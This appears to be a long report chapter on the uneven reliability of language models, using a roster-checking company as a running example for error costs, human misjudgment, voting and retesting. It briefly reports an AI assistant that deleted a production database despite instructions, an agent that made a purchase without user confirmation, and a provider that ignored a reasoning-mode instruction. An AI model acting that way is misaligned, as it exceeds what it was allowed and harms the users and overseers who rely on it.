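As a comparison for ADeLe, Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the difficulty of each question from 1 to 5. These ratings predicted GPT-4o's own success with an AUROC of 0.77 on familiar tasks. They predicted Llama 3.1 405B's success just as well, so they seem to reflect how hard questions are for models in general rather than any special insight GPT-4o has into itself. Averaged over all 15 models, the ratings' AUROC was 0.73 on familiar tasks and 0.70 on new benchmarks. ADeLe's 18 scales predicted success better, but on new benchmarks their AUROC was only about 0.05 higher.

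Difficulty ratings were much less useful within a single exam. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one verified answer. The problems are private to keep them out of training data. A second version of each problem added a red herring, typically 37 words that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. The models answered each version five times with a request to explain and five times without, which produced 45,402 usable answers. Another language model marked the answers, and a second marking model agreed with 97.6% of the marks in a sample.

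The models got 58.7% of the answers right without the red herring, and adding it lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points. Of the 38 models, 37 did worse, one of them by 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't noticeably reduce the drop caused by the red herring. Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

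The wrong answers were hard to recognise. When Akimitsu asked for explanations, the final answer followed from the model's stated reasoning 85.9% of the time without the red herring and 84.6% with it. The models also repeated their answers across the five attempts about as consistently with the red herring as without it. A reviewer who checked only whether the answer followed from the explanation, or whether the model gave the same answer twice, would have missed most of the errors the red herring caused.

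In separate requests, Akimitsu asked the models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings had a correlation of only −0.185 with accuracy on the original problems. (A perfect rater would have a strongly negative correlation, because higher ratings mean harder problems.) This table divides the pairs of model and problem into four groups by the model's rating of the original version:

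| Model's rating | Correct without red herring | Correct with red herring | Loss in points | Never solved without red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The models could identify the hardest problems to some extent, but they did no better on problems they rated 1 to 4 for difficulty than on those they rated 4.2 to 6.5. Even on the problems a model rated easiest, a third of its answers were wrong, and about half were wrong when the problems included a red herring.

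The red herring lowered accuracy most on the problems that models rated as easy, partly because accuracy can't fall on a problem that a model never solves even without one. Such cases were three times as common in the hardest group as in the easiest. When Akimitsu left them out, the link between easy ratings and larger drops weakened and became only marginally significant. As a share of the original accuracy, the loss was still larger in the easiest group (26%) than in the hardest (16%).

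The title's claim of "more confident" has less support. The models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could well be due to chance. Difficulty ratings also differ from confidence, since a model might correctly rate a problem as hard and still give its own answer a high probability of being right. Asking for that probability could measure confidence better.

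These were also graduate problems, and models may judge their own answers more or less accurately on simple structured tasks. Bhatia's small model judged its moves poorly on nearly solved puzzles, where it was very confident in wrong ones. The roster company can check its own model by asking for a probability with every answer in the test. If the model gives 99% to nearly all of the 30 rosters it gets wrong, as well as to the 970 it gets right, its confidence won't help anyone find the mistakes.

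## How people misjudge where a model will work

When neither an assessor nor the model's confidence identifies the wrong answers, users have to rely on their own judgment. They decide which jobs to give the model and which answers to check based on where they expect it to succeed.

### Why unforeseen errors cost more

A wrong answer does most of its damage when someone acts on it without noticing the mistake. Suppose the roster company's model makes 300 mistakes a month, 220 of them in 2,000 photographed rosters and 80 in 8,000 typed ones. The clerks expect trouble with photographs, so they check 90% of those but only 5% of the typed rosters. If they catch every mistake in the rosters they check, 22 get through from the photographs and 76 from the typed rosters. The typed rosters contain about a quarter of the model's mistakes but more than three quarters of those that reach the staff.

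If the clerks had this backwards, and checked 90% of the typed rosters and 5% of the photographs, 217 mistakes would get through instead of 98. They would also have to check 7,300 rosters instead of 2,200.

People can misjudge where a model will work because it has improved. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, give the example of addition. Early models failed at sums like 20 + 183, so nobody used them to add. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people may start using one as a calculator, then find that it gets 3913 + 92 wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues, in economic terms, that a model's usefulness depends on both its average quality and whether users can tell where it is reliable.

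In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm EY, cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), fewer than a third of users regularly checked what AI produced.

### The human generalization function

People who see a model answer one question often form an opinion about how it would do on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this the human generalization function. It takes a question, the model's answer to it and a second question, and returns the person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will get the second question right.

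An online survey used 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model.

People didn't change their estimate for most random pairs of questions. Few would expect a model to be better at arithmetic because it could answer questions about a television sitcom. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 judgments in all.

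People's reactions were fairly predictable. BERT achieved an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting whether they would change their estimate, compared with 0.60 for a predictor based only on whether the first answer was right. Mistakes affected people more than successes did. BERT estimated that the average chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Difficulty also seemed to matter. A right answer to a basic question about colour would do little to change expectations about advanced chemistry, but a wrong answer would make people doubt the model.

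Judging from one answer how someone will do on other questions is sensible with people, and it is why exams are useful. In a smaller survey about chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues told participants that the answers came from either people or AI systems, but not which. The participants' predictions were more accurate for people. With language models, the same reasoning can be badly wrong. Participants who saw a correct answer to a question about consumer spending became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 70B answered the spending question correctly and got the arithmetic wrong. It also correctly tracked players swapping positions in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical question.

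### How a better model can do worse

Suppose a manager is choosing between two models for three kinds of job. The newer model makes fewer errors on all of them:

| Job | Jobs a month | Older model's errors | Newer model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check typed rosters | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| Check photographed rosters | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Answer questions about employment law | 100 | 80 | 3 |

The manager tries both on a legal question. The older model gets it wrong, so the manager trusts it only with typed rosters. The newer one answers like a lawyer, so the manager assumes it can read a photograph and gives it all three jobs. Its error rate in use is 8%, compared with 2% for the older model.

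Whether this matters depends on what an error costs. If each right answer saves $10, the monthly results are:

| What the manager does | Right | Wrong | Net gain if an error costs $20 | Net gain if an error costs $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model for typed rosters only | 98 | 2 | $940 | $580 |
| Newer model for everything | 276 | 24 | $2,280 | −$2,040 |
| Newer model for everything except photographs | 196 | 4 | $1,880 | $1,160 |

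The newer model is better when errors have minor consequences, even if the manager trusts it too much. When the consequences are serious, the manager does better with the older model, whose weaknesses are obvious. The newer model would still be the best choice if the manager knew not to give it photographs.

The general rule is that if an error costs α times as much as a right answer gains, using the model pays when:

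chance of a right answer > α ÷ (1 + α)

At $200 an error, α is 20 and the threshold is about 95%. Photographs, at 80%, fall well short of it.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this reversal in eight real models, using 500 random pairs of questions and BERT's predictions of what people would believe. A model scored higher when predicted confidence was high for its right answers and low for its wrong ones. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, had the worst (0.466). At a threshold of 99%, the two swapped places, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379.

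That reversal is very small and could well be due to chance. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is close to the average chance of failure that people would give to questions the model gets wrong. The score was a little under 40% for both models. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that people foresaw GPT-4's failures no better than Alpaca's. Participants also saw only one answer before revising their estimate, whereas real users usually see many.

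### The 2024 *Nature* study

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues' study, which appeared in *Nature*, asked whether models at least avoid errors on the items people find easiest. (Its first author, Lexin Zhou, later led the work on ADeLe.) It used five types of task:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within a given distance of another
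- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as extracting the domain from an email address

The researchers tested 32 models from three families, OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and BigScience's BLOOM, with 15 phrasings of each kind of request. They also surveyed people about how hard the items were, and used the results to estimate the percentage of average people who would fail each one.

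Models made more errors on items that people considered harder, so a user's sense of difficulty was somewhat useful. But models still made errors at almost every level of difficulty, however low. The one exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest items, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items. These results were the main evidence for difficulty discordance, though "easy" is relative here. One basic science question, about what happens when light shines through a diamond, scored 37 on the difficulty scale, which means people expected more than a third of others to fail it.

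Zhou and colleagues also counted how often models avoided answering. The early models often produced something that wasn't an answer, so users could at least tell that something was wrong. GPT-4 almost always gave an answer, even when it was wrong.

In a second survey, people judged whether models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong ones, even on items they could recognise as hard. Most participants weren't experts, so specialists might have caught more of the science errors. The only exceptions were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking takes little effort and people rarely accepted wrong answers. These exceptions are encouraging for simple structured tasks as long as someone checks the answers, which are checkable by definition.

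### What has changed since 2024

The study left out models that reason before answering or use tools, and its accuracy figures are now out of date. The best models of late 2026 get nearly all of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try, so progress is no longer limited to hard questions.

Other findings have held up better. The same models do noticeably worse on that exam's stricter measure, so there is still no range of easy questions that they answer without errors. Models also still tend to answer when they should decline, as Wu and colleagues found with impossible requests.

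Other studies have also linked models' errors to human difficulty. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) used 160 problems that involve finding the most likely explanation. People got 82.5% right on the problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it failed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word in an everyday problem could produce similar errors in people and models. Users should find such errors easier to foresee.

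How hard people find a question is becoming a poor guide to whether the strongest models will get it wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human attempts failed. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) used questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, for which official human error rates exist. Models' failures followed those rates more closely in some model families than in others, and reasoning before answering changed which questions models solved as well as how many.

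### Hard successes and silly mistakes

People seem to assume that what is hard for them is also hard for a model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, got 82% right, while people averaged 67%. It did about equally well on the problems people found easy and the ones they found hard, but participants expected it to do worse on the harder ones. They also raised their expectations more after it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and lowered them more after it failed an easy problem than a hard one.

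Silly mistakes can make people trust a model too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real mistakes by Dewey, a usually accurate chatbot that gives parenting advice. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about baby food are equally useless, but the second looks much stranger. Parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake lost more trust, and 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable kind.

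Rejecting a model that is good at most things because of one absurd answer can be as serious a mistake as trusting it everywhere because of one brilliant answer. If the roster company's manager had first seen the newer model misread a photograph, the company might have rejected it and lost its help with employment law.

### The consultant experiment

The best-known evidence that professionals also misjudge models is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues. It gave some of 758 management consultants access to GPT-4 and compared their work with that of the rest. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary between tasks a model does well and tasks it does badly. Two tasks that look equally difficult to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

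On realistic tasks inside the frontier, the consultants with GPT-4 did substantially better. On a business problem that the researchers chose because it lay outside the frontier, those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without AI. Access to the model made them worse at a problem that many of them could presumably have solved unaided.

The 19 points come from one task, chosen to be too hard for a model that is now old, so they don't show how often AI harms professional work today. A current model might well solve the problem. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also didn't test a simple structured task. But their result shows that training and professional experience in a field don't necessarily help people notice when a model's answer in that field is wrong.

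### Whether experience corrects expectations

These findings may not apply to experienced users. The consultants were using a new tool, and Vafa and colleagues' participants had seen only one answer. Someone who works with a model every day should learn where it fails, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's generalizations to change as they understand models better.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn whether to trust a language model. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about subjects like physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation showed how much participants had come to trust it.

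When participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, the model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong, 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that a good record made no difference. People trusted the model at first and became more sceptical only when they had evidence of its mistakes. In another experiment, participants trusted models more than human advisers (83% and 65%).

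Five conversations are a short test, and the questions were hard to check. In a trial with other students, people got 47% right, slightly less than guessing would give. A roster is easier to check because a clerk only has to read it, but a clerk who trusts the model has little reason to do so. If the model gets 1% of the typed rosters wrong and the clerks check 5% of them, they will see about four of the month's 80 mistakes, and the model will seem almost perfect to them.

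Even with frequent feedback, some people don't learn when to choose an AI over a person. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants decide 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. There were two kinds of problem, marked by colour. People succeeded on 78% of the first kind and 23% of the second, while the AI succeeded on 66% of each, so the best policy was to choose a person for the first kind and the AI for the second. By the end, 55% of participants had worked this out, but 34% chose the AI for everything.

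The experimenters picked those success rates to make overuse of the AI likely. Over ten problems of each kind, overuse would lose participants only about one right answer in 20. The AI's presentation also mattered. In this version, it had a name and appeared to type its replies. When the experimenters presented it as a plain "black box", 73% of participants found the best policy and only 15% used the AI for everything.

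People may also learn a model's average accuracy from experience without learning which answers to doubt. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed both affected their trust considerably, but the confidence score on each prediction had little effect. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on answers that sound certain, and cites evidence that models are less accurate when they express certainty.

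People don't always judge their own experience accurately either. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) finds that people overestimate the benefits of using AI on simple tasks.

The objection holds for people who regularly learn which answers were wrong, especially if they can tell the different kinds of task apart. It is much weaker when errors are rare and nobody reports them back. What people learn may also stop being true when the company changes models. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that several weaker ones tended to fail on the same requests, while Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the 12, had the most distinctive pattern of failures. A clerk who had learned where one of the weaker models went wrong could look for errors in the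 wrong places after switching to Claude.

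## Deciding whether to deploy and when to test again

The roster company now knows how often its model makes mistakes on typed and photographed rosters. It still has to decide which rosters to give the model, what to do with the answers, and how long to rely on its test results.

### Stating an operating region

A model's operating region is the set of inputs on which tests have shown that it errs rarely enough for a stated use. The region depends on the use because an error rate that is fine for a first draft may be far too high for payroll.

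In the earlier example, the model got 1% of typed rosters and 11% of photographed ones wrong. The company might therefore limit the region to typed rosters and write it down like this:

| Part of the statement | Roster task |
|---|---|
| Inputs covered | One-week rosters typed in a spreadsheet or email, with three shifts a day, at most eight people a shift and no missing days |
| Error rates allowed | The model misses at most 3% of rosters that break the rule and wrongly flags at most 2% of the others |
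| Evidence held | 3 misses in 300 rosters that break the rule, and 10 false alarms in 1,000 that follow it |
| Conditions | The model's exact version, the prompt, the settings, the reply format and the date of the test |

The method behind the 3/n rule gives upper bounds of 2.6% for misses and 1.7% for false alarms, so the evidence supports both limits. About 400 typed rosters a month break the rule being checked, and 7,600 follow it. Each month, the company should expect roughly 4 misses and 76 false alarms, but plan for as many as 10 misses and 129 false alarms.

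Photographs are outside this region. Rosters from a site with four shifts a day are also outside it, even if people find them no harder, because nobody has tested the model on them. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an extreme case. Claude Opus 4.6, using software hand-built for the purpose, scored 97.1% on a puzzle game the software's makers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

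Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that organisations set minimum thresholds an AI agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to real use, and that these thresholds rise with the agent's autonomy. Aviation and nuclear power have long worked with limits of this kind. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it should not work alone.

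Their measurements suggest that buyers can't assume newer models will meet such thresholds. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model did every task five times, and again with reworded instructions and simulated technical faults. Accuracy rose much more than reliability did. Most models handled the faults well, but many were sensitive to rewording. The study used only two benchmarks and doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

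### What errors cost each month

Suppose every mistake that gets through costs the company $50 in phone calls, overtime and corrections. A clerk can check a roster in about a minute, which costs 50 cents, and catches 90% of the model's mistakes. For 10,000 rosters a month, the figures are:

| Model's error rate | Errors without a check | Cost without a check | Errors after a check | Cost with a check |
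|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 300 | $15,000 | 30 | $6,500 |
| 1% | 100 | $5,000 | 10 | $5,500 |
| 0.1% | 10 | $500 | 1 | $5,050 |

The check saves $8,500 a month at an error rate of 3%, but it loses $500 at 1% and $4,550 at 0.1%. It pays when:

error rate × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of checking one roster

With these figures, that means an error rate above 0.50 ÷ (0.9 × 50), or about 1.1%. If an error cost $500, the threshold would be 0.11%.

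A clerk who reads every roster to check the model's answers could look for double shifts without the model, at about the same cost. The model saves money only if the company leaves some answers unchecked or finds a cheaper way to check them than using a clerk.

The model's fees matter less. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A roster that uses 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost about 5 cents, or $480 a month for all the rosters. Anthropic recommends its smaller Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, but the company deploying the model would have to test Haiku separately.

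An ordinary program would cost almost nothing to run, but managers would have to fill in a standard form. If the form took an extra minute per roster, also valued at 50 cents, it would cost $5,000 a month. Errors from an unchecked model with a 1% error rate would cost the same, but with the program, the only errors left would be the managers' typing mistakes.

### Letting code apply the rule

The company can also split the job. The model turns each email or photograph into a table, and a program looks for double shifts. The program numbers the week's shifts from 1 to 21 and reports anyone whose name is in both shift *i* and shift *i* + 1, for each *i* from 1 to 20. (A double shift that runs from Sunday night into Monday morning needs two weeks' rosters, and a model that sees one roster at a time would miss it too.)

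The model can write this program. A person should then review it, test it on rosters with known answers, and reuse it, because writing a new program for each roster could introduce bugs like those that crashed many of Claude's programs in the Chinese office examination.

Models that can run their own code have done well on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave its first milestone prize in 2026 to a small open model from Tufa Labs that plays by writing and running Python. In one experiment described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra wrote separate programs to find its way through a maze, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. It wrote another to check its predictions against the game.

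Code prevents mistakes in applying the rule, but it can't detect that the model has misread the roster. If the model copies Joy's name into the wrong shift, the program will correctly apply the rule to a table that contains that error.

### Checking answers by rule

A program can catch some of those misreadings by checking that every name is on the staff list, every shift has the right number of people, and each person has the number of shifts in their contract.

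In the roster from the testing section, Sam and Joy work on Monday night. If the model writes "Jay" for Joy, a check against the staff list catches the mistake. If it writes "Ana", the name is valid, but Ana now has one shift too many and Joy one too few. But if the model swaps Joy with Lee, who works on Monday evening, everyone's shift count stays the same. Joy's double shift disappears from the table, so the program reports "none".

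Checks like these cost almost nothing per roster, so they are worth running even if they catch only some errors. They also suit other jobs. In the customer-service tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation in every model. An ordinary program could often recalculate the amount from the booking.

### Repeating and comparing answers

Running the model several times and taking the most common answer can make it much more accurate. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites early experiments in which this kind of voting raised accuracy on grade-school word problems by 17.9 percentage points. But voting helps only when the runs make different mistakes.

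Suppose a model gets a particular roster right with probability q, and its wrong answer is always the same. The majority of three independent attempts is right with probability:

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

Taking the majority answer from three independent runs raises a 90% chance of being correct to 97%, but it lowers a 40% chance to 35% and leaves a zero chance at zero. Voting favours the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is correct.

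*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes N attempts are worth, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors:

effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes and a hundred count as 3.3. At a correlation of 1, any number of attempts counts as one vote. The paper concludes that giving each attempt a different strategy, the obvious remedy, did not work in competition mathematics.

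In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested voting with up to 64 attempts on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and 65.7% for another. Average accuracy still rose slightly, because accuracy improved a great deal on a few questions. These models got most of the questions wrong, so voting would do far less harm on rosters that a model nearly always gets right. But the errors left after voting would be those the model makes on most of its attempts at a roster.

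When a model answers the same problem repeatedly, reasoning makes its wrong answers more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found this in all ten comparisons, which turned reasoning on and off in two sizes of the open model Qwen3 and left everything else the same. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers matched from 30% to 49%. Reasoning was still worth using, since it reduced the share of problems that the models got right less than half the time from 37% to 14% on average.

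Shared errors often come from misread pictures. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote among three runs of Gemini scored 77.4% on questions about videos, while a single run scored 78.5%. When Gemini was wrong, two or more runs often contained the same misreading, such as counting one object twice because it appeared in two shots.

Asking several different models doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

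Repetition works better as a way to find doubtful answers. The company could run every roster twice and send a person only those on which the two answers differ. The three models from the testing section all average 97%, but they would benefit very differently:

| Model | Rosters a person must check | Errors that could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| A, with a 3% chance of error on every roster | 582 | 9 |
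| B, which gets 6% of rosters right half the time | 300 | 150 |
| C, which gets 3% of rosters wrong every time | 0 | 300 |

Model C would nonetheless score best on one of the measures that Rabanser and colleagues use. They calculate each task's consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. Model C gets a perfect 1 and model A gets 0.88. A task that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds, so a buyer has to check accuracy as well as consistency.

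### Sending doubtful rosters to a person

Models' stated confidence has become better calibrated, but users can't necessarily rely on it to tell which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on customer service tasks, but not noticeably better on general-assistant tasks, where some of the newest models had got worse.

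Internal measures of confidence can be just as misleading. Bahuguna found that when a model's answer differed from its own most common answer to the same question, the model typically gave the option it chose at least 700 million times the probability of the next best. Althoubi found that when the smaller Qwen3 model gave its answer a higher probability, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A company that relied on this signal could make its checks worse by switching reasoning on or off.

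Something visible in the input is usually safer. Checking all 2,000 photographed rosters costs $1,000 a month and catches about 198 of their 220 errors, which saves $9,900. Checking the 8,000 typed ones costs $4,000 and catches 72 errors, which saves only $3,600. The cheapest policy is therefore to check every photograph and leave most typed rosters alone:

| Policy | Errors that get through | Cost of checks and errors |
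|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 300 | $15,000 |
| Check everything | 30 | $6,500 |
| Check photographs only | 102 | $6,100 |

The company should write this policy into its software, because clerks who choose for themselves may trust the wrong answers. It also needs a small random sample of typed rosters to find out whether their error rate changes.

### Limiting what an unchecked answer can do

The calculation so far assumes that every error costs $50. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are benign but some are catastrophic. If one error in 500 led to an accident that cost $50,000, the average cost of an error would rise from $50 to about $150. Checking would then save money at any error rate above about 0.4%, so the typed rosters would need checking too.

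For the same reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score, since an average can hide a rare disaster. They cite an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions not to. In another case, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

The company should restrict the model through permissions rather than instructions in the prompt, which the model can break. The model's account might be able to read rosters and flag them for a manager, but not edit them or message staff. A false alarm would then take a manager a minute or two to check. Permissions don't help when the model misses a double shift, because the shift goes ahead unless someone acts.

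### How fast a measured weakness can disappear

All these decisions depend on test results that can go out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a clear recent example. Players have to discover the rules themselves, so it isn't a simple structured task, but people can solve every game without training.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
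| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The early scores understate what the models could do. The Decoder explains that the test divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the model takes, then squares the result. A model that needs 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, even though it solved it. Still, the early failures were real. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook a key-matching game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves on the wrong goal.

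Part of the later rise came from the software around the models. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without changing the model.

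According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rules out software built for the benchmark. A company can apply the same distinction when it reads a published score. A score obtained with adapted settings is relevant if the company will use those settings too.

Even without adaptation, the best score rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months. Models also improved greatly on earlier ARC tests. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles that take people about five minutes each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. A current model should also have little trouble with most of Karpathy's 2024 examples,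 such as comparing 9.11 with 9.9, if it can reason first.

### Whether unevenness is shrinking

One view is that models' weaknesses are temporary. The ARC record supports this, and so does progress in robotics, where Moravec's contrast between reasoning and movement seemed most likely to hold. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general model, briefly ranked first on a test of robot control, ahead of specialised systems. It was still much too slow for most real work, because it paused for seconds before each movement.

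The other view is that present methods produce unevenness, so new gaps will replace the old ones. Morris and colleagues write that the frontier "is, and will likely remain, jagged", though they allow that this could be a passing stage. *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) argued that models reason well only where their knowledge is broad enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes a similar case in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. Like Karpathy, he points to answers that a program can check, and he adds that in mathematics programs can also generate endless practice problems. Success in mathematics does not necessarily mean a model can read PDFs reliably or obey hard rules.

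Astra's later results weaken the argument that progress stays within mathematics and programming. With the adapted setup, it solved nearly all the ARC-AGI-3 games without instructions. But those games have fixed rules and definite goals, as ARC Prize points out, so they are closer to mathematics than to most office work. On a test using real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Those questions are harder than a roster, but the result means Astra could still be quite inconsistent in the kind of work Marcus has in mind.

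New gaps are weak evidence for the second view, because researchers deliberately look for them. ARC Prize designs each test to be easy for people and hard for AI, then replaces it once models succeed. Even if models' weaknesses were becoming much rarer, they would still score low on each new test at first.

The kind of task test designers need to find a gap may be more informative. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will require test-takers to invent new ideas, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Many people would find that hard too. If designers can no longer find whole categories of task that nearly everyone can do but leading models can't, that kind of unevenness is shrinking.

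The first view therefore has better support for well-known, testable weaknesses, especially when a model has good software around it. There is much less evidence on rare errors in ordinary tasks. To settle the question for those errors, someone would have to test successive models on the same representative sample of easy tasks, chosen without regard to what models get wrong. The jaggedness index could summarise the results, but nobody has yet published such a series of tests.

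### When to test again

The company can decide when to retest without settling this dispute. If gaps close quickly, its reasons for excluding photographs may soon be out of date. If new gaps replace old ones, its evidence for typed rosters may not apply to the next model.

For a new model, the company should repeat the full test, including the rosters that the old model got right, because newer models sometimes do worse. According to Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 85.6% on a programming benchmark where the earlier Opus 5.5 had scored 91.2%, although Fable was better at most other things. The test should include photographs, because the new model may be good enough to bring them into the operating region. Where the provider allows it, the company should also lock the exact version it uses, so that an update can't change the model before the company tests it again.

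**A new prompt, setting or reply format** also calls for a full test. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The company should also confirm that a setting has taken effect, for example by comparing the length of the outputs. Althoubi describes a provider that accepted an instruction to switch a model's reasoning mode and then ignored it.

**New inputs.** A new kind of roster needs its own sample, but the old evidence still holds for the old kinds. A change in the mix matters even if every roster is of a familiar kind. With 20% photographs, the overall error rate is:

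0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1% = 3%

If the share of photographed rosters rises to 40%, the same model's error rate becomes 5% and its monthly errors rise from 300 to 500, so the company may need more clerks. It can calculate this increase from a monthly count of each kind of roster, without running a new test.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because conditions can drift from those of the original test. Even if it knows of no change, the company could have a clerk check 100 random typed rosters a month, at a cost of $50. The sample would contain four or more errors about 2% of the time at the expected error rate of 1%, but about 74% of the time if the rate had risen to 5%. Four errors would therefore be a good trigger for a full retest, while one or two would be normal.

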